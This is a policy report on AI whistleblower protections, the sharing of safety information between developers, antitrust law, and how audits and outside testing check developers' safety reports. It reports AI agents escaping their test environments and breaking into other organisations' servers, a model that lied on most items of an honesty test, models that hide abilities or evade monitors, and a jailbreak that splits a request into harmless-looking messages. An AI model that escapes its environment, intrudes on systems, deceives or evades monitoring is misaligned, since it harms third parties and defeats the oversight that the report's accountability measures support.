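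The California Legislature's *SB 53* is slightly broader for employees than for companies. Its whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models in general, so a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger from a model too small to trigger the company's own duty to report. The chapter also counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. LawAI argues that anyone working on information security could therefore qualify as a covered employee, although a court might read the definition more narrowly.

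Protection for employees is weakest when their company hasn't broken the law. Suppose a product engineer in California sees an agent get into a stranger's server without hurting anyone. The company has no duty to report this, so its silence isn't a violation. The engineer isn't clearly covered, and the danger may be far short of catastrophic. The engineer could argue that the break-in violated a computer crime law, but such laws usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count. In Illinois or New York, the engineer would only have to show a reasonable or good-faith belief that the agent posed a substantial and specific danger.

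Companies wanted narrower protection to keep trade secrets from leaking. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, some would use the protection unfairly. But the law protects reports to officials and people inside the company, not to newspapers or competitors, so extending it to contractors and ordinary engineers would put few secrets at risk. US laws on aviation, cars and railroads already protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, according to the Public Press's comparison.

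### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee in California who sues for retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to the company's actions against them. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation before the trial, and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. The order stays in force during an appeal. If the employee wins, the company may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

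These rules matter more than the fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. SB 53's $1 million penalty doesn't apply to retaliation.

### The anonymous internal channel

California and Illinois require large frontier developers to give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee who raised a concern every month on the investigation. It must also share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with any officer or director the employee has accused.

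A company can only send monthly updates to an employee who reports anonymously if the reporting channel allows two-way messages, for example through a mailbox that the employee opens with a code. An ordinary web form on a company laptop is unsuitable because it can record who filled it in.

LawAI found two risks for employees who report. First, SB 53 doesn't forbid a company to try to find out who wrote a report, which is easier if only a few dozen covered employees can use the channel. Opening it to all staff and contractors would make the author harder to identify and bring in more information. Second, employees need only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An honest employee with weak evidence could use the channel correctly, lose anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

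LawAI also objects that the state's own channels don't guarantee confidentiality, but the Assembly committee's analysis describes a partial guarantee. SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The analysis doesn't mention a confidentiality requirement after that review.

### What makes people speak up

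Fear of reprisal is well founded, at least in cases of fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the employees who could be identified as having exposed a fraud, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their job change significantly. Cases with a known whistleblower may be worse than average, but they are also the ones colleagues hear about.

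At AI companies, much of an employee's wealth may be in company equity. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate hearing that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures, but it doesn't mention the loss of equity. A covered employee could argue that taking equity away is retaliation. Companies could help by promising in writing that no safety report will affect anyone's equity.

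Money can also encourage people to come forward. In the same fraud study, employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. None of the AI laws offers a reward. Even if they did, a share of a $1 million fine wouldn't make up for a lost career in AI, so penalties would need to be much larger for rewards to work.

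People also need to know their rights and believe that reporting will make a difference. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with requiring companies to post employees' rights in the workplace. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* was written by a pilot who once strayed into restricted airspace after a garbled radio call and reported it to NASA's confidential system. It argues that a reporting system for AI will succeed only if confidential reports lead to public lessons. An employee who reports a concern, then hears nothing for months and sees nothing change, will probably not report again, and neither will colleagues who know about it.

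Good legal advice also makes reporting less frightening, because an employee can lose the law's protection by making a small mistake about whom to report to. METR recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting, even through an internal channel. It lists several organizations that help people find a lawyer, including a legal defense fund for AI safety whistleblowers that also pays some of the costs.

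It is too early to tell whether employees use the new routes. GovAI's list of those who revealed the failures of 2026 doesn't include employees, though employees may have reported some of them confidentially. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymized summary of covered employees' reports. Few reports could mean that little went wrong or that people were afraid to speak, so companies should also ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they have seen a serious safety problem and not reported it.

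## Sharing safety information between developers

An employee who reports a weakness in a model helps their company fix it, but other companies' models often have the same weakness. Developers train on overlapping data, use similar methods to teach their models to refuse dangerous requests, and connect them to the same kinds of tools. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on several others.

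Suppose a developer discovers that people can get weapons advice from its model by splitting a request into ten harmless-looking messages, and it fixes the safeguard the same day. Anyone who knows the trick can still try it on a competitor's model, and the competitor may not find out until someone succeeds. The first developer could prevent this by sending the competitor a short message describing the trick.

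### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle what they could share. The Forum had also tried the idea on a small scale by alerting researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

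The agreement covers three kinds of information. The last column gives invented examples of how a member might use it.

| Information | What it includes | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data, other ways around safeguards | Try the same attack on its own model and train the model to resist it |
| Threats | Attempts to break into or manipulate models, and who is behind them | Look for the same network addresses in its own logs |
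| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons or cyberattacks; the ability to act without human direction | Add a test for the capability before its next release |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing safer models, planning for incidents, testing models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety rules, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in a member's own systems.

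These limits are hard to enforce. If one company warns that its new model can run a hacking operation for a week without help, competitors also learn that such a model is possible and roughly when the company built it. Their engineers can't forget this when planning their own research. The Forum describes its legal and technical safeguards only in general terms, as a system for secure, confidential exchange that protects intellectual property and complies with competition law. It doesn't explain who checks how members use the information, or what happens if they misuse it.

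### What the agreement has produced

The evidence comes from the Forum itself. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Its May brief adds that the sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

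Neither document gives the number of warnings or an example of one member fixing a weakness because another had warned it. The Forum could publish that number, the typical delay between discovering a weakness and warning other members, and the share of warnings that led to a fix, without helping attackers.

The agreement, which was meant to deal with the competition problem, has limits. In June, more than a year after the companies signed it, the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under competition and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

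The clearest example concerns distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. US developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on a huge scale. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports Meserole's testimony that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about discussing even how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to stop it.

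The Forum planned to try sharing with frontier companies that aren't members, but it has not announced any results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They are modeling it on the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body could make prompt warnings, which are now voluntary, a condition of membership.

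### Who should receive the warnings

Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute information get any from the others. The rule is meant to stop companies from receiving warnings while withholding their own discoveries.

An invented example shows why sharing can work. Six developers can each find one serious weakness a year by spending $2 million on tests. Knowing about a weakness saves a developer $1 million, whoever found it. The table shows one developer's yearly gain if the other five contribute.

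| Rule | It tests and contributes | It does neither |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives the warnings | $4 million | $5 million |
| Only contributors receive them | $4 million | Nothing |

If every developer receives the warnings whether or not it runs tests, each does better by leaving the tests to the others, and if all six do so, nobody finds anything. Sharing warnings only with developers that share their own makes testing worthwhile.

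A seventh developer, small and without a test team, would have to spend $8 million to find a weakness. Seven warnings are worth only $7 million to it, so it doesn't join, and its model keeps weaknesses that the other six have repaired. Attackers will go to that model. The people they harm had no say in whether the developer joined, and the $7 million doesn't include their losses.

Reciprocity therefore tends to exclude the developers that most need the warnings. It also encourages token contributions, because Kolt and colleagues don't set a minimum for how useful a contribution must be.

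The Forum's agreement restricts sharing to members, which can exclude companies with useful evidence. When unknown agents attacked Hugging Face, which isn't a member, in July, the six companies could have checked its evidence against their own logs, but the agreement gave Hugging Face no way to ask them.

A better rule would have developers send urgent warnings about a weakness to every company whose model probably has it, but share research, test data and detailed methods only with contributors. This would keep most of the incentive to take part. A careless company might leak a warning, so the warning should describe the defense and leave out the working attack where possible, as under differential disclosure.

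### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. Kolt and colleagues would include these developers, and Meta, which has released weights, belongs to the Forum. But a warning is much less useful to such a developer after release. The developer can't change the copies people already have, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter overnight. Users can also cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The developer can only fix the next version, so it needs to hear about a weakness before release.

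The Forum has no Chinese members, and its members treat Chinese developers mainly as a threat. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which could look like ordinary use. Companies that compared suspicious accounts might notice a pattern that none could see alone.

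Chinese labs often publish the weights of their models, and a distilled model can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards. According to Just Security, Meserole told Congress that the US lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to only four to six months, partly because of distillation. A dangerous capability that a US company restricts today may therefore be freely available within six months.

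This is a good reason to withhold details of how US models work from Chinese developers, but not to withhold every warning, because a jailbroken Chinese model can help a terrorist anywhere. A US company that wanted to warn a Chinese developer would have to consider export controls, one of the two areas where Meserole asked for guidance. The company could avoid choosing recipients by publishing a defense openly, but this only works if the defense doesn't reveal the attack.

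### What competition law allows

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. US courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

Most safety warnings don't affect prices or what companies sell, but some exchanges of safety information come close to doing so. The ratings below are an interpretation, and no court has ruled on these cases.

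| What rivals share or agree | Risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak and its repair | Low | Both products improve, and the companies still compete |
| Signs of an attack, such as network addresses | Low | Companies in other industries already share these |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Medium | They can reveal how good the product is and when it will be ready |
| A decision to refuse the same customers | High | It could be an illegal boycott |
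| Prices, costs or release dates | High | Rivals could use them to avoid competing |
| A joint delay of new models | Highest | It limits what customers can buy |

A company can reduce the risk in the third row by removing dates and product names and letting only safety staff see the results. The risk in the last row is much harder to reduce. Just Security warns that a court might treat a joint delay as automatically illegal, and that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

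Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. CEI, a free-market research group, complained that they did so "without providing any replacement guidance". The agencies have since asked for comments on new guidelines. A company can ask the agencies about a specific plan, but they often take months to answer, which is too slow when a jailbreak is already spreading.

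Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law hinders joint safety work. A Just Security article argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason companies don't work together more. Its authors advised the sponsors of a bill that would change the law, so they have a stake in that conclusion. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Both may be right, since a company lawyer who is unsure of the law can block an exchange that a court would allow.

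### The Schiff and Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, with a companion in the House. It follows a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014 the two agencies assured companies that antitrust law shouldn't prevent them from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained unsure, and in 2015 Congress wrote the protection into law.

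The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks, including help with weapons, loss of human control, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It would protect two activities:

- Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, without notifying anyone.
- They could agree to delay or limit a model, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

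Either way, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that other motives played at most an insubstantial part. If six companies delayed their models for safety tests, and an executive at one of them sent emails welcoming the chance to catch up with a rival, that company could lose its protection. A company that receives information would also need internal controls on how it uses that information. The bill wouldn't permit companies to use a warning to disguise price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price information.

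The protection is a defense that a company raises after being sued, so it wouldn't prevent lawsuits, and a cautious lawyer might still advise against a borderline exchange. The bill would also require the Justice Department to keep the notices secret, so customers might never learn that companies had agreed to hold back a product.

Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill, Gold reported in September (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

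### The lawsuit and the case for guidance

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, arguing that this was an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for an exemption.

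The suit concerns a slowdown, so a win for the plaintiffs wouldn't make it illegal to warn a competitor about a jailbreak. A win could still make companies more nervous about talking to one another. Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work could begin without one.

The request met strong opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The head of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

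Antitrust experts were also skeptical when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked them about coordinated slowdowns for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can easily change or withdraw it as the technology develops.

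Guidance tells companies what federal agencies will do, but, as the lawsuit shows, it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. It would probably be best to separate the two activities in the bill, warnings and joint delays. The agencies could issue guidance on warnings now, and Congress could protect warnings by law with little danger to competition. Joint delays deserve a slower debate, because they are what most of the critics object to.

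### When sharing replaces reporting

Under the four AI laws, a company's duty to report depends on what happened and not on whom it told, so the Forum's worry that joining a sharing group could trigger such a duty doesn't apply to them. But a warning from another developer can lead a company to discover its own incident. If one developer describes how its agent escaped, another may check its logs and find that its agent escaped the same way and injured someone. Under the New York and Illinois rules, the second developer would then have 72 hours to report.

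Some companies might avoid checking for problems if they had to report what they learned through sharing. Exempting that information would be worse, because a company could then avoid reporting any awkward discovery by sharing it with other developers first. Lawmakers could protect the shared message from use as evidence while still requiring companies to report the event. They should also make clear that telling competitors never satisfies the duty to report to the government.

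Keeping the legal definition of a reportable incident narrow is a less obvious way to avoid reporting. The Forum wants voluntary channels to handle most near misses, and its own channel is open only to members. It is exploring ways to share with governments, but until it does, six companies could know about a dangerous pattern without any regulator knowing. The Forum could reduce this risk by giving regulators a quarterly count of its warnings by type, without names or details. If members had exchanged 40 warnings about escaped agents but filed no incident reports, regulators would know to ask why.

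## Checking that reports are true and complete

Regulators who saw 40 warnings about escaped agents and no incident reports would know something was wrong. But they couldn't tell whether companies had lied, left things out or never noticed their own incidents, and each problem needs a different check.

### Four ways a report misleads

| Problem | Invented example | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A company writes that staff reviewed every alarm, but they reviewed one in ten | Compare the report with internal records, through an audit, a subpoena or an employee |
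| Omission | A report covers biology and hacking but leaves out loss of control | Compare the report with the law and the company's framework |
| Weak test | Testers tried a dangerous task 20 times and stopped | Have independent testers repeat it with more time and better tools |
| Undetected incident | An agent used a stranger's server for a week and no monitor noticed | Listen to victims, search the logs again, test the monitors |

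A report can be true even if the test behind it was weak. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. If testers try 20 times, there is a 67% chance that it fails every time, and they can honestly report that result. They would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Undetected incidents are harder to catch, because they are missing from both the company's records and its report. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left their test environment and were misusing other people's resources. If so, an auditor who compared OpenAI's reports with its list of known incidents at the end of June might have found nothing wrong.

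### The rules against false statements

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. "Material" generally means important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision.

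Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company would have a defense if it tested carefully and wrongly concluded that its model was harmless, but not if its engineers had told managers that the tests were broken.

This exception makes it hard to punish developers for weak tests. California sets no minimum standard for testing, so the Attorney General would have to show that relying on a particular test was unreasonable, and experts may disagree about how much testing is enough.

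A large developer must also follow its own framework. Outsiders can check this rule more easily, because anyone can compare a public framework with a public report. But only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which are small for companies of this size. A watchdog that finds a breach can publish it and hope that the Attorney General acts.

### Enforcement so far

No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The EU's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, doesn't appear to have fined a frontier developer either.

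California's most serious action, the November suit against OpenAI, relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September and subpoenaed the company on 30 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

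In one claim in the suit, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. SB 53 would require the state to show that a statement concerned catastrophic risk, but the Unfair Competition Law does not.

The fines could be small. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, at $2,500 per violation, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might instead count the people a misleading statement reached, and the total could then be much larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either fine. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,'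 Lack of Oversight*).

According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI also withheld details of its incidents from the state. If so, even investigators with the power to demand documents can't yet check whether the company's public account is complete.

In November, Public Citizen and three other private organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders, not money. Private plaintiffs can use this law only if the practice they object to has cost them money or property, so a judge could dismiss the case without examining how the companies controlled their agents.

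### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

The best-documented dispute over whether a company followed its own framework began when the Midas Project, a nonprofit AI industry watchdog, compared OpenAI's documents with one another. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year.

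OpenAI had published a new framework in May. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the document that California's law requires. It sets out four categories of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Hacking, weapons and loss of control each have three tiers. For loss of control they are, in short:

- Tier 1: the model can do complex tasks, though not as well as an expert, and deceives people only in narrow situations where testers push it to.
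- Tier 2: the model roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection in many kinds of test.
- Tier 3: the model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

Outsiders had good reason to want to know the tier of each new model after OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems over the summer. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but didn't publish their tiers. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards (the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models), and no sections corresponding to the four categories.

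The system cards did contain risk assessments, but OpenAI based them on its older Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level, meaning the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI therefore disclosed the danger of hacking, but the Midas Project objects that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer framework explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had described the two documents in much the same way when it published the newer one.

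The wording of the framework gives each side something to work with.

| What OpenAI wrote | Which side it helps |
|---|---|
| It uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable" | OpenAI, which can argue that tiers are optional |
| Most of the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially" | OpenAI, except on self-improvement, which it excluded from this caveat |
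| "Currently, we estimate the severity and probability of harm" from weapons, hacking and loss of control | The Midas Project, because OpenAI describes this as existing practice |
| Before accepting a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | The Midas Project, because staff can't review a tier that nobody assigned |
| "We document a justification" for accepting the risk | OpenAI, because a company can document something without publishing it |

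The Midas Project probably has a better argument than the missing tiers. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carries out under its framework, along with the results. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the risk of losing control. If it did this for Astra, it should have published a summary. If it didn't, it has to explain why an estimate was inappropriate or impracticable for a model it considered so capable. The Attorney General could make progress by asking whether anyone at OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, and which one.

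No outcome of the complaint is public. California's November suit alleges in general terms that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but it relies on the older laws.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It thought OpenAI's "high" rating of the model's hacking ability should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", according to Fortune (2026). Nobody was responsible for settling the question before the model's release.

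### Similar disputes at other companies

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher lists further cases from the Midas Project's tracking of safety policies. The account comes from the accuser, but its details are specific enough to check.

In August 2025, xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. A result so close to the limit is a good reason for an outsider to repeat the test, though it proves nothing by itself.

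In February 2026, Google released a version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that Google had done further tests and that these confirmed the release was safe. The report on Gemini 3 Pro may have been accurate, but it described a different model from the one Deep Think users had.

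Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI also has two frameworks, which create a similar division between what a company says it does and what a state can enforce.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said one reason to loosen it was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold would have forced a costly slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but the same concern applies to any company that tests its own models. The more a company stands to lose from a bad result, the less outsiders should rely on its own tests.

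### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer covered by Illinois's SB 315 must hire an independent auditor each year. A company that becomes large after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

The auditor must know about the safety of frontier models, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have no financial interest in the developer. The auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to work on site and sign a confidentiality agreement.

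The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to correct them
- the quality of the developer's internal controls
- the auditor's methods, staff and procedures for avoiding conflicts of interest

The lead auditor has to sign the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer has to put a summary and a redacted copy online and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can ask for access to the full version, which the developer has to keep for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. A developer that doesn't get an audit can face the same civil penalties as for other violations.

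In this procedural audit, the auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed a framework, and whether it released the required reports. Nobody has to check whether the model is safe or whether the company's tests could have detected a danger.

An audit like this would still have helped in the Midas Project's dispute. An auditor with access to internal records could have checked whether OpenAI had assigned tiers and, if not, asked why. The public would have had an independent opinion instead of two conflicting press statements. That opinion might have come late, though, since a yearly audit can take place many months after people start using a model released in June. An auditor might also accept the wording "where appropriate and practicable" without questioning it.

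The company chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on fees that depend on the findings prevents the most obvious abuse, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself or requiring companies to change auditors every few years.

### What a deeper audit would need

Gallagher argues that independent auditing doesn't help much if the standards are weak, since a company can write a framework that is easy to pass. The article uses financial accounting as its model, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. For AI, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

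Auditors would also need raw test results, the right to rerun tests, and the complete logs of a sample of the company's agents. They could use the logs to estimate how many incidents the company has missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a company's monitors flagged 40 incidents last year. The auditor searches the same logs in a different way and finds 30, of which the monitors had flagged 24, or 80%. If the monitors caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 50. The company and the auditor together found 46, so about four remain undiscovered. The true number would be higher if some incidents were hard to find by either method.

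There are good arguments against going much further. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. Auditors with full access could also leak secrets or become targets for hackers, and few people outside frontier developers have the skills to audit one. The public might treat a clean audit as proof that a model is safe, when the science of testing can't support that conclusion.

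These objections apply most strongly to auditors deciding how much risk is acceptable. They apply much less to checking facts, such as whether staff ran the tests a report describes, whether they tested the version the company released, and whether the incident list matches the logs. A state could require these factual checks now and leave judgments about acceptable risk until experts agree on more of the standards.

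### Independent testing in the EU

Under the EU Code of Practice, outside evaluators work with the model itself. Companies should engage them for each new frontier model, and at least every six months after that for their most capable models. The Code also describes what evaluators should have, to the extent that the risk assessment calls for it and security allows.

| What evaluators should have | Why it matters |
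|---|---|
| Versions of the model with few safeguards, if they exist | They can measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| The model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the scores it gives to possible next words | They can look for signs that the model recognizes a test or hides an ability |
| The model's specification, hidden instructions, training data and earlier test results | They can check whether the model has already seen the test questions |
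| At least twenty business days before release | They can keep trying after the first approach fails |
| Enough computing power, staff and engineering support | They can run hundreds of attempts instead of a handful |

The recommended twenty business days, or four weeks, is a long time at the current pace of releases. OpenAI moved from a preview of GPT-5.6 to the full model in about a month. Evaluators can work alongside the company's own testers, so the release doesn't have to wait an extra four weeks, but the company would need to give them a nearly finished model and then avoid changing it much. The time is worth protecting because a two-day visit might not have turned up the weaknesses that David Rein found in Anthropic's monitoring over three weeks.

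Companies also don't have to use outside evaluators for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. This avoids wasting time on minor updates. But the company makes that judgment first, and Google's argument about Deep Think shows how a company might use the exemption for a model that performs much better than its predecessor.

California doesn't require outside testing. A large developer has to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it could lawfully report that none did. Ziosi and her coauthors list a stronger system for evaluating and assessing models among the things California still needs.

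### Comparing companies from outside

Scorecards compare what companies have written, which can help a reader see which omissions are unusual. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks on four aspects of risk management. The table gives the median score and the "peer ceiling", which is roughly the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found in any of its competitors' frameworks.

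| Aspect | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who is responsible for decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The typical company could more than triple its governance score by copying practices its competitors had already adopted, so poor governance is hard to excuse. In risk analysis, however, even a company that copied everyone's best work would score only 39%. The study suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analyzing AI risks may still have to be invented. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly justifying the change.

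These scores measure documents, so a company could score well for a detailed framework that it ignores, and a careful company that writes little would score badly. The figures also date from December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before OpenAI published its current framework.

In the Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their policies. The panel can notice a broken promise, but its grades depend on the experts' judgment and on what the companies disclose, so it can't find information that a company successfully hides either.

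Companies get better scores on scorecards for making detailed promises, but vague promises are safer under the state laws. As long as a poor score does a company little harm, its lawyers will probably prefer to keep its promises vague.

### A checklist for judging a published report

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the report cover every risk named in the company's framework? | A category is missing, or the report follows a different framework |
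| Did the company test the version that it released? | The results come from an earlier model or an unnamed "snapshot" |
| How hard did the testers try? | "No evidence of risk", without the number of attempts, the tools or the state of the safeguards |
| Did the company set its danger threshold before the test? | The threshold changed recently, or the score falls just short of it |
| Who outside the company tested the model? | No names, a few days of access, or no right to publish |
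| How did the company look for incidents? | A low count with no description of the monitoring |
| What did the company leave out? | Redactions without reasons, or less detail than in the last report |
| Does anyone else's account agree? | Victims, employees or regulators describe events that the report doesn't mention |

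## What authorities do with reports

An accurate report prevents harm only if someone acts on it. In the invented warehouse case, the company's notice reaches California's Office of Emergency Services at 7:00 on a Sunday morning, while engineers are still looking for other affected systems. SB 53 requires the office to review the notice, but the law's section on incident reports, which CounselStack reproduces, sets no deadline. It also doesn't require the office to answer the company, warn anyone or check the repair.

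### From receipt to publication

A thorough authority would take seven steps. None of the three state laws requires all of them.

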